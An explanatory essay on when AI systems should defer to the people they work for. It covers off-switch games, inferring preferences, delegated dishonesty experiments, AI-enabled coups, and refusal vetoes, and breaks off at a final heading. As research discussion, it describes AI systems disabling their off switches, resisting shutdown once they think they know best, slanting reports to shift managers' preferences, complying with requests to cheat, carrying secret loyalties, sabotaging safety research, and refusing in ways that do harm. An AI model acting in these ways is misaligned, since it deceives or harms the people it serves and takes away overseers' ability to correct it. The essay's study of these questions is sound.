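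A principal who doesn't know how accurate or aligned an agent is can sometimes find out by experience. Herrmann and colleagues suggest sometimes delegating a repeated decision and sometimes keeping it, then gradually favouring whichever has produced better results. In their simulations, this reliably settled on the right answer when results didn't vary much, but rare large errors make results vary a lot. They also warn that the method helps less as the stakes rise. A hospital could use it to decide who sets the weekly theatre target, but not who decides whether to close the orthopaedic ward, because it can't repeat that decision to compare the results.

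## Whether to follow the stated order or the inferred goal

A hospital that lets its managers set every target still needs a rule for orders that look like mistakes. A manager might tell the software to cancel Thursday's hip operations when everything in the records suggests that the manager wants those patients treated. The software could follow the order or act on the goal it has inferred.

### An off switch that the machine can disable

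*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the simplest model of this choice. A robot considering an action has three options. It can act in a way nobody can stop, for example by disabling its off switch. It can announce the action and wait while a person either allows it or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to them.

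Suppose the action is worth 10 with a probability of 60% and −10 with a probability of 40% (invented figures). Going ahead is then worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2 on average. If the robot waits for somebody who never makes a mistake, only the good actions go ahead, and the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A person who gets it wrong with probability *e* will block some good actions and allow some bad ones, so the average falls to

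0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Waiting is better than going ahead as long as this is above 2, which means *e* has to be below 0.4, so somebody who is wrong a third of the time is still worth consulting.

If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, going ahead is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*. Waiting is now better only if *e* is below 0.05, so the robot would override a person who is right 94 times in 100. In both cases the limit on *e* equals the robot's own estimated chance of being wrong, so the robot is in effect comparing its error rate with the person's. That makes sense if the robot's confidence is justified. But if the action is good only 60% of the time and the person errs 10% of the time, the overconfident robot gets an average of 2 by going ahead, when it could have had 5 by waiting.

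The limit on human error is looser when a mistake would do more harm than success would do good. If a bad action is worth −100 instead of −10, a robot that is 95% sure should defer to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time. Even very confident software therefore has good reason to let people stop it from closing a hospital ward, though perhaps not from ordering more stationery.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person never errs, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives, however confident the robot is. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain what the action is worth will wait only for a person who never errs. For waiting to help, the person's decision also has to depend on what the action is worth. If only lightning ever tripped the switch, the robot would learn nothing from being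 switched off and would have no reason to leave the switch connected. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people who make mistakes, and warns that systems whose learning models ignore uncertainty may disable their own off switches.

Sometimes the machine should keep control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The car's goal is clear, and the toddler can't judge how well the car is pursuing it.

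They assume that adults err more often when less is at stake. The chance that a person allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, the person misjudges an action worth 10 about 12% of the time and an action worth 1 about 45% of the time. This favours deference because it makes people most reliable when the stakes are highest. Real managers can be badly wrong about something serious, for instance when they have all misunderstood the same report. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors.

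In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### Orders that don't match what the person wants

In the off-switch game, a person can only say no to the robot's plan. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider the reverse case, where the person gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to carry it out or do something else.

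Each action has several features, which for a theatre list might include the number of patients treated and the hours of overtime. The person gives each feature a weight, and an action's value is the weighted sum of its features. The robot isn't given the weights and has to infer them from the orders. The person orders each action with a probability proportional to exp(value/β), so they usually order good actions but sometimes order worse ones. At β = 2, for example, they are about 2.7 times as likely to order an action worth 2 more than another.

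The autonomy advantage is how much better the robot does by using its own judgement:

autonomy advantage = E[value of the robot's action − value of the action ordered]

A robot can do better than one that always obeys only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot, given a correct model of the person, never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational.

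Suppose, for example, that software assigns equal probability to two goals a manager might have, which are to put the most urgent patient first or to put the longest-waiting patient first. It also assumes that the manager gives the order that suits their goal 90% of the time. If the first order is for the longest-waiting patient, the software raises the probability that waiting time is the goal to 90% and follows the order. But suppose the manager puts the urgent patient first five times and then gives a sixth order for the longest-waiting patient. Each of the first five orders multiplies the odds in favour of urgency by 9, and the sixth divides them by 9, which leaves them at 6,561 to 1. The software treats the sixth order as a mistake and books the urgent patient.

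If the manager never made mistakes and the software had that information, it could not explain the sixth order as a mistake. It would have to infer that the manager had some third goal, under which all six orders were correct, and it would carry out the sixth order.

In their simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the robot 10 possible actions at each step, described by 10 features, and set β at 2. They drew the features and the person's weights at random. The robot acted on whichever weights made the past orders most likely. Its advantage grew to the maximum possible, and its obedience fell until it followed only orders that were already the best. Robots working for less rational people gained more in the end but took longer, because those people's orders revealed less about what they wanted.

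When the robot's model left out features that the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had always obeyed. In the hospital, the manager's sixth order might have been correct because the longest-waiting patient had someone to look after them at home only this week. Software that tracks only urgency and waiting time couldn't represent that reason, so it would treat the order as a mistake. Giving the robot irrelevant extra features did much less harm. It became more obedient but still ended up with the full advantage.

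Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. It obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one it works out what it would have done if that were the only order it had received. With their method of inference, this should nearly always match the order, because the most likely explanation of a single order is that the action was the best one. The exceptions are orders that no set of weights could justify. Suppose three theatre lists treat 10, 12 and 14 patients, and the software assumes that managers care only about the number of patients. A manager who cared only about that would choose 14 to treat more patients or 10 to treat fewer, so one who chooses 12 must care about something else.

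If the robot disagrees with too many of the ten orders, it keeps obeying from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

The test can miss other faults. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that mistakes two different actions for the same one. Suppose the hospital's software records "postpone" and "cancel" under a single code, and cancels the operation whenever it acts on that code. During the trial, the managers postpone some operations and the software predicts the code correctly every time, but once the trial ends, it starts cancelling operations.

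### When the machine thinks it has learned enough

The robot in these simulations obeyed less as it learned more. The off-switch game does not show this effect because the robot can learn what the person wants only from that person's decision, a limitation Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the robot in the first example could disable its switch, study the person's past decisions, and then decide for itself with a 2% chance of error, and that studying those decisions reduced the payoff by 0.5. This would be worth 6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 5.3, whereas waiting for the decision of a person who errs 10% of the time would be worth 5.

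The article *updated deference* generalises this objection as the problem of "fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the problem as a response to Russell's research group by MIRI, the organisation of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

An AI might be unsure which of three goals is right but believe that people know. When they reach for the off switch, it concludes that it has probably been pursuing the wrong goal, and it lets them shut it down. But it could do better by watching people until it works out the right goal, and then pursuing that goal itself. At that point it has nothing more to learn from them and no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down.

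The obvious fixes don't work well. If the designers make the AI believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about the right goal, it has no reason to think people will pursue that goal if it lets them take over. If they give it doubts that no evidence could resolve, it will average over the remaining possibilities and treat the average as a fixed goal.

An AI that had inferred the right goal would do no harm by pursuing it. The objection is that nobody knows how to write starting assumptions that reliably lead an AI to the right goal, and that an AI with the wrong assumptions would resist attempts to change them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a hypothetical AI that is trying to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, but asking people about colours won't lead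 it to question whether they want paperclips.

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely sets of preferences the person has. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code that makes it value the risky action at 54 when it is really worth −50. The faulty robot will take the risky action no matter what anyone tells it or what it learns about the person, because it values that action at 2 or 54 and the safe one at only 1. It causes the loss of 50 in 5% of games, which is an average loss of 2.5 per game. The remaining games yield at most 2 each, so the average result is negative. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot's values give it no reason to obey.

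The average result rises to 0.9 if the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, because the person can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. But a robot will avoid situations in which the switch works if it can. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a properly working robot shut down instead of doing its job. A reward equal to the one the robot expects from carrying on works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's total reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises that total. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that designers can check thoroughly and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

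### Deference that doesn't depend on doubt

Several later proposals try to make a machine accept correction even when it is confident. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims a small set of separate objectives is enough to guarantee this in a version of the off-switch game where the person and the machine see different things. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes this framework as "lexicographic", meaning a higher-ranked objective always comes before a lower-ranked one. If the managers' power to stop the software ranked above treating patients, no number of extra patients would justify disabling the switch.

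A strict ranking helps because shared aims aren't enough to ensure that a machine accepts shutdown. *The Oversight Game* reports a finding by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an aligned machine to resist it. For example, hospital software with test results its managers haven't seen may resist because it predicts that they would stop it by mistake.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes modifying any goal so that a machine pursuing it will accept updates. It points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to do what people want, and building one is a difficult, unsolved problem. Another reply, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes to Christiano, is that rewarding deference in training and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown may produce a stable tendency to accept correction. The machine would then defer out of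 something like habit, without calculating each time whether deferring is worthwhile.

These proposals answer the argument about full updating better than they answer Carey's objection. A proof about a machine with a particular ranking of objectives doesn't apply to a machine that acquired a slightly different ranking through a coding error or an accident of training. Managers who have only stopped the software over small matters also can't be sure that it will defer to them over large ones.

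Doubt can also fail to make a machine correctable when the person has no way to convey what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot building a shape out of blocks. They have stacked two blocks and have two left. The person will place one, and then the robot will place the other. One possible shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

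Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot gives that only a 25% chance. The person puts a block at the side. Someone building the first shape would always do this, and someone building the second would do it half the time, since either block can go first. The robot's probability for the first shape therefore rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40%. The robot still considers the second shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes it. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, with the same result. The robot was uncertain and the person made no mistakes, but the person could not have got the right shape with either move.

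Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot treat the person's move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the second shape could have shown that by putting their block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the first shape. They prove that this works in games where people can signal any goal without giving anything up. The method also requires the person to act as though they were signalling, and a manager who doesn't know how the software interprets choices might put a block at the side for no particular reason. Lazarski and Fisac argue that reading actions this way gives people more control even when the robot's model of them is inaccurate.

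### Telling a mistake from an unusual preference

In most of these models, the machine is given a roughly accurate account of how people make mistakes. A real machine would have to infer this as well as people's goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can't do so from behaviour alone.

They divide a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is whatever turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's biases. A machine sees only the actions, and many combinations of reward and planner would produce the same ones. If a manager always books the most urgent patient first, there are at least three possible explanations:

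| What the manager wants | How the manager chooses | What helpful software would do |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients treated first | Always picks the best option | Find faster ways to treat urgent patients |
| Urgent patients treated last | Always picks the worst option | Move urgent patients to the end of the list |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | Nothing |

The second explanation is absurd, but it predicts the manager's bookings exactly as well as the first. Watching the manager for longer won't show which explanation is right, because all three make the same predictions for every future list. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine can already predict everything the person will do.

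When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both what the manager wants and how they choose turns a program for the first explanation into a program for the second, and adds hardly anything to its length.

The true explanation is probably longer than any of the three. A real manager wants many things and has particular biases, and a full description would have to say how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore lead the machine away from the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the crude explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming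 language. They conjecture that the realistic one is more complicated, and offer several arguments for this.

The machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think people share many of these assumptions, which would explain why we often agree about who has made a mistake.

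The very weak assumption that people usually get some of what they want rules out the self-defeating manager. Choosing between two sensible explanations is harder. Suppose a manager keeps one bed empty every night, and this saves one emergency patient a year from being turned away (invented figures). The manager may know how rare these emergencies are and think that avoiding one is worth at least 365 nights of an empty bed. Or the manager may believe that they happen ten times a year, in which case each one has to be worth only about 37 nights. Software that starts filling the bed would override an unusually strong preference in the first case and correct a mistaken belief in the second.

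### Assuming, learning and asking

Systems that infer people's goals from their behavior usually assume that people are roughly rational and that their mistakes are random. Random mistakes tend to average out, but many human mistakes go in the same direction every time. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. A machine that expects only random mistakes can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

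The same thing could happen with surgeons who always allow 90 minutes for an operation that takes two hours. If the software models their timing errors as random, it will infer from 20 late finishes in a row that they prefer to work late.

Designers can tell the machine about a specific bias, which works well if they choose the right one. The bias can even make it easier to infer what people want. In a simulated example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever they want, so their choice reveals nothing about their goal. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer. But if designers choose the wrong bias, the machine can reach strange conclusions. Shah and colleagues imagine a machine that assumes the student cares too much about immediate pleasure. It concludes that the student must enjoy writing late at night, and might delete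 the paper so they can enjoy writing it again.

The machine could also learn people's biases from data. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people moving around a grid of rewards and penalties. Some were overconfident and walked too close to danger, and others could see only nearby rewards. In one version of the method, a neural network first learned how a person pursued goals by studying tasks where it knew what the person wanted. It then used this to infer what the person wanted in new tasks.

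Learning the human bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network only approximated planning, and this approximation reduced accuracy much more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that machines would need to combine learning from data with known facts about human bias, at least for the foreseeable future.

Neural networks have improved a lot since 2019, so the approximation may hurt the results much less today. Better networks would still need tasks where somebody has told them what the person wanted. If the managers went through 50 old theatre lists and marked the ones that went as intended, the software might learn that surgeons underestimate how long operations take. But the managers would be supplying the normative assumptions themselves by deciding which lists count as mistakes. The method also assumes that people plan in the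 same way across similar tasks, but a surgeon who is bad at estimating operating times may be good at judging urgency.

Asking people takes less effort than studying their behaviour, and it can settle cases that behaviour can't. The software could ask the manager with the empty bed how many emergencies they expect in a year. If the manager says ten, the software can show them the records and see whether they change their mind. This works because the question is about a fact, so the software can check the answer independently.

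Asking people what they want is less reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on details as small as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. A manager who forgot about urgent cases when writing the target may forget them again when the software asks whether the target is complete.

An overconfident machine may also fail to ask. In the first off-switch example, a perfectly reliable answer would raise the expected value from 2 to 6, so the robot should be willing to give up as much as 4 to get it. At 95% confidence, the same answer would raise the expected value by only 0.5. If asking would lower the expected value by 1, because the manager is busy and the operation has to wait, the robot won't ask.

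### Preferences that the machine changes

Human preferences change over time, though the discussion so far has treated them as fixed while the machine works them out. *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that Carroll and colleagues have explored this subject. A machine may cause some of those changes itself, and Russell counts preventing this among the unsolved problems with his own proposal.

Suppose the managers care most about the sickest patients, and they rate the software's best schedule at 70 out of 100. The software also writes their weekly report. If the report mentions only average waits, the managers may gradually come to care mostly about average waits, which are easier to shorten. After six months they rate a new schedule at 95, though they would have rated it 50 by their original standards. Software that tries to satisfy whatever the managers want at the time will do better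 by writing the report this way. It could be right about their preferences throughout, and the managers would not want to switch it off.

The software could instead judge every schedule by the managers' original preferences. This would remove the incentive to slant the report, but it would also ignore any manager who had changed their mind for a good reason, such as meeting the family of a patient whom the staff had missed. Using the later preferences would respect that manager's change of mind, but would also reward the software for slanting the report.

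Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where their actions serve their own goals very badly. The slanted report would count as manipulation if it led managers to approve schedules that didn't serve their real aims. But to apply this test, the machine has to know those aims, and whether the managers' new enthusiasm for short waits is a mistake or a change of mind.

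## When the person setting the goal means harm

Managers misled by a slanted report would want the software to correct them, but a manager who is hiding the longest waits from inspectors would not.

Suppose a manager tells the software to "tidy up the waiting list before Thursday's inspection". An honest manager means that it should remove duplicate entries, and a dishonest one means that it should remove the patients who have waited longest. In this invented example, carrying out the honest manager's wish benefits patients by 10 points, carrying out the dishonest one's costs them 50, and misreading either does nothing. If a share *h* of managers are honest and the software reads them correctly with probability *q*, the average effect on patients is

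*q* × (10*h* − 50(1 − *h*))

If 90% of managers are honest, this equals 4*q*, so patients gain as the software gets better at reading people. If 80% are honest, it equals −2*q*, so the same improvement leaves patients worse off.

Letting the software ask the manager or wait for approval, as the robot can in the off-switch game, doesn't help either, because the dishonest manager would stop it from sending inspectors the true figures. To protect the patients, the software has to give some weight to their interests regardless of what the manager wants. Russell intends his machine to serve human preferences in general, which would include the patients', but he counts malicious preferences among the problems he hasn't solved.

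### Cheating without asking for it

People with harmful aims don't always state them. They may give a vague goal and leave the machine to work out the harmful part. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game in which participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results. For each roll, they were paid the number they reported in US cents. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, while reporting ten sixes would have earned 60.

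In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those with a program instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each face of the die, such as "if it shows 1, report 6". Others trained the program on one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the program, and the half who did behaved almost identically to those who used it in the first study.

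| How participants reported | Share who were honest | Share who would look honest if they chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% | Almost none |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% | Almost none |
| Chose the example reports | About 50% | 33% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% | 14% |

The last column is calculated from the number of options. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so anyone who misunderstood the dial, or thought a middle setting was a fair compromise, counted as a cheat. But confusion can't explain the whole result. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that between a third and a half of these cheats chose the most dishonest setting. That is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial, about twice what random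 choice would produce. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how much people over-reported.

The researchers suggest that people cheat less when cheating would make them feel dishonest. Writing "if it shows 1, report 6" is plainly lying, whereas somebody who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to specify a false report. This can't be the full explanation, because the people who wrote rules had to spell out their lies and still cheated more than those who reported for themselves, which the researchers hadn't expected.

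Businesses can give vague goals too. The Max Planck Institute's summary mentions a ride-sharing app whose pricing algorithm encouraged drivers to move elsewhere, creating an artificial shortage that raised fares. Probably nobody told the algorithm to do this, and it was following a loosely defined profit goal.

Letting software choose the goal can make bad intent easier to act on, because people have to admit less of what they want as the software fills in more of the goal. A hospital manager who would never order a clerk to delete patients from the waiting list might still tell software to "get the waiting figures as low as possible". Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding systems that let people claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions. The hospital's software could, for example, show the manager that its plan would remove 40 patients from the list, and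 wait for approval before going ahead.

### How often agents refuse

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a language model. By the writers' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, far fewer than with the dial, and the share was about the same for machines as for people. Independent readers put the share at 40%, perhaps because some writers preferred to hint. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

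The agents' responses differed more. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, 42% of human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. The people who refused gave up money, because they could earn 5 cents for each report that matched the writer's wishes. Carelessness doesn't explain the refusals, since human agents followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. In a fourth study, participants declared income they had earned, and a 35% tax on it went to the Red Cross. When asked to declare nothing, 26% of human agents and 61% of GPT-4's responses complied, both lower than the rates for inflating die rolls.

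Köbis and colleagues then tried warning the models. Three newer models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) still mostly complied in the die-roll game when a message reminded them that dishonesty was wrong. Only an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked reliably. A dishonest manager won't add such a ban. The hospital could add one automatically, but only for the kinds of dishonesty it had thought of.

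These models all date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may be very different for current ones. A game played for a few cents is also weak evidence of how a model would respond to a request to do serious harm. Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also describes earlier experiments in which people who chose another person to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give the least away.

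### Seizing power without followers

A few refusals can be enough to stop a plan that needs many people. Suppose a plan needs ten agents, any of whom can block it. If the agents are people who each independently go along with it 42% of the time, all ten will do so about once in 5,900 attempts. Ten copies of the same model would probably all give the same answer, so if the model complies 93% of the time, the plan could succeed nearly that often. Real conspirators have better odds than one in 5,900 because they choose their helpers carefully, but they still have to find those helpers.

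*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, applies similar reasoning to political power. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups. In 1973, two senior US officials resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. If machines replaced all these people and obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer need anyone's support.

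This could happen without anybody planning a coup at the start. Forethought imagines a military that rushes to buy robots as tensions with a rival rise. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which comes first when the two conflict. The robots might then obey a later order to seize the parliament, when human soldiers would have stayed in their barracks. A coup might not need many robots, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces did not intervene.

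The argument depends on machines far more capable than today's, and this route to power also requires governments and armies to rely on them. The machines need not be misaligned. A machine that did exactly what its principal wanted would be ideal for the purpose, so making machines more obedient could increase this particular danger.

Copying can also help prevent harm. An army can't train every soldier to refuse an illegal order, but if a model reliably refused, every copy of it would too. Forethought therefore wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around security measures. It also wants autonomous military systems to refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal.

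One advantage of using the law as the test is that neither the manager nor the machine chose it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should reject illegal actions even when these would serve their principals. The proposal draws on agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. It assumes that agents have their own duty to obey the law, because principals could otherwise profit from harm their agents did for them.

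The law doesn't cover every harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an act that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful when an AI does it at superhuman speed or on a huge scale. Many laws also depend on what somebody intended, which is hard to establish for a machine. Forethought adds that some steps towards a coup may be legal, such as building an AI system that is secretly loyal to one person.

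### How the check can fail

A machine that screens orders for bad intent will often flag innocent people, because most orders are honest. Suppose the hospital's software receives 10,000 orders to delete records, and 50 of them are dishonest. If it flags 90% of the dishonest orders and 5% of the honest ones, it will flag 45 dishonest orders and about 498 honest ones. Only about one in twelve flagged orders will be dishonest, even though the software is fairly good at telling the two apart.

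People can also deceive the AI. Forethought notes that AI systems will, by default, have much less context than people and be easier to fool. A clerk might have heard in the canteen that the inspectors are coming, while the software has only its records. A dishonest manager could tell it that the patients have moved away, or spread the deletions over many sessions so that none looks odd alone. For this reason, Forethought recommends keeping logs and reviewing them afterwards. A leader could also use another AI to write a careful legal justification for each step of a coup.

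Even an AI system that judges intent well gets most of its idea of harm from its developer. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* compares AI companies to a recruiter hiring humanity's entire future workforce, with a wider range of personalities to choose from than people have. Letting the system overrule a dishonest manager therefore moves some of the manager's power to the company that trained it.

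The AI developer may well be more trustworthy than the average manager, but its failures would be more widespread. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have one manager, and 1% of managers are dishonest. On average, 10 hospitals will have a dishonest manager, and inspectors can compare their figures with those of the other 990. If one developer supplies the AI for all 1,000 hospitals and there is a 1% chance that it is dishonest, the average number of hospitals affected is still 10. But there is now a 1% chance that all 1,000 are affected at once, and inspectors would then have no honest hospital to compare them with.

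*AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a chief executive could replace staff with obedient AI systems and have them make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, until a secretly loyal system ended up in the army. Researchers have already built models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but Forethought thinks it would be very hard at present to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing. It recommends independent audits and buying military systems from several suppliers.

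Having several suppliers helps less with dishonest customers, who can choose the machine least likely to refuse. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people saw agents' past die-roll reports before choosing one, and they preferred dishonest agents. They were also more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A developer whose model refuses to cheat could lose these customers to one whose model cheats, unless the law holds both developers to the same standard.

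### Why a veto needs less justification

The software can recognize that a manager's goal is harmful without knowing which goal would be best. To refuse to delete the patients from the waiting list, it only needs to judge that the order would do harm. Choosing its own goal instead would require a higher standard for comparing many possible goals, and honest people often disagree about that standard. Nearly everyone at the hospital would agree that the list should be accurate, but they might argue for months over whether to put the longest-waiting patients first.

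A refusal also does less harm when the suspicion is wrong. Suppose stopping a dishonest deletion gains 100 points, and refusing an honest one loses 2, because the manager has to ask a colleague to do it. Over the 10,000 orders, refusing whenever the software is suspicious gains (45 × 100) − (498 × 2), or about 3,500 points.

Suppose the software instead adopts the goal of exposing the manager, so it locks them out and sends the records to the inspectors. This gains 150 points if the manager is dishonest but loses 20 if the manager is honest. The total is (45 × 150) − (498 × 20), a loss of about 3,200 points. With these figures, exposing the manager does more good than refusing only if the software is more than about 26% sure that an order is dishonest, but only about 8% of the orders it flags are.

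Stronger evidence could therefore justify letting software go further than refusal, but the other two weaknesses would remain. Someone who can fool software that only refuses orders can stop it from working or get it to follow a bad order. If the software also acts on its own judgement, they can turn it against an honest manager by inventing a scandal. A corrupt developer can similarly do more with machines that pursue their own goals than with machines that only refuse other people's goals.

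An agent that refuses to cheat can still do the task honestly. The human agents in the die-roll game had to submit ten reports, so many of those who wouldn't cheat reported the true rolls. They didn't need a goal of their own, because the task already defined an accurate report. Similarly, the hospital's software can refuse to falsify the list and still produce a correct one.

Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues that AI systems should volunteer help as well as refuse harmful requests. Good people do this, like a lorry driver who stops at a crash or a city planner who mentions a flood risk unasked. As AI systems take on more of the world's work, the combined benefits of such actions could be large. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI managing deliveries notices a pattern of orders that suggests somebody is making a biological weapon, a warning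 sign that an AI trained only to do its job would ignore.

Much of this falls well short of a machine substituting its own goals for a person's. A machine that mentions a flood risk is making a suggestion that people can ignore. Even a machine that alerts someone to the suspicious orders leaves the next decision to them, although a false alarm could still be very unpleasant for an innocent customer.

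Forethought accepts that an AI with broader good intentions might seize power to act on them, or might make dangerous behaviour harder to recognise. Researchers who caught an AI sabotaging their safety research would normally take that as clear evidence of misalignment. But an AI taught to act for the good of society might have sabotaged the work because it thought the results would help somebody misuse AI. Forethought proposes ranking such motives below accepting human correction and below rules against deception and law-breaking. It also considers delaying these motives until the risk of misalignment is low, and building AI systems that only refuse in the meantime, but it isn't convinced that the delay would be worthwhile.

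### When refusing does harm

The case for a veto assumes that stopping is fairly safe, which isn't always true. A car can't safely stop in the fast lane of a motorway, and software that runs a ventilator would kill the patient if it refused to continue. In the deletion example, the software's refusals do more good than harm only if each wrongful refusal does less than about 9 points of harm. Deleting duplicates can wait until Monday. A legitimate order to clear 30 beds after a train crash is urgent, but it might look very suspicious to software with no information about the crash.

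A refusal also does more harm as people come to depend on the machine. It is an inconvenience if the hospital still has clerks who know how to run the theatre list, but it can halt surgery if the hospital let them go five years ago. The software could even choose the hospital's goal by vetoing every target but one, and each refusal might look reasonable by itself. To prevent this, the hospital has to limit the grounds for refusing and require the software to give its reasons.

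An emergency exception to the veto would give somebody planning a coup a strong reason to declare an emergency. Forethought warns that leaders are most likely to deploy obedient systems with little scrutiny during crises. A hospital manager with something to hide could likewise claim that an urgent deletion would protect patients.

Requiring a second manager to confirm the order may work better than dropping the check. If 1 manager in 200 is dishonest, both managers will be dishonest in about 1 of every 40,000 randomly chosen pairs. The software could clear the beds as soon as the second manager confirmed the crash, although a dishonest manager who could choose the second one would pick a friend.

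## Leaving the choice of ultimate values to a machine

A second manager can stop a dishonest order, but not a mistake that both managers regard as good practice. Doctors once commonly hid cancer diagnoses from patients because they thought it was kinder. A colleague would probably have agreed with the decision, and checking it against the hospital's objectives would probably have supported it too, because hiding the diagnosis served the values its staff held.

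Serious moral mistakes, such as slavery, have lasted for centuries. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that people today may be doing things that will look just as bad to their descendants. If somebody in 1800 had built a powerful machine to preserve the values of the day, it might still be defending slavery.

The most ambitious proposal for delegation responds to this problem by having people describe a method for finding better values and a superintelligence, a machine much more capable than any person, carry it out. Bostrom calls this "indirect normativity" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) contrasts it with programming the right motivations directly, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Bostrom points out that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. He thinks a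 superintelligence is more likely to get such questions right.

Yudkowsky writes that if he listed ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. If each right had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the whole list would be right less than 3% of the time. Under the proposal to leave the choice of ultimate values to a machine, the machine would work out those values as well as the goals that follow from them.

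### Coherent extrapolated volition

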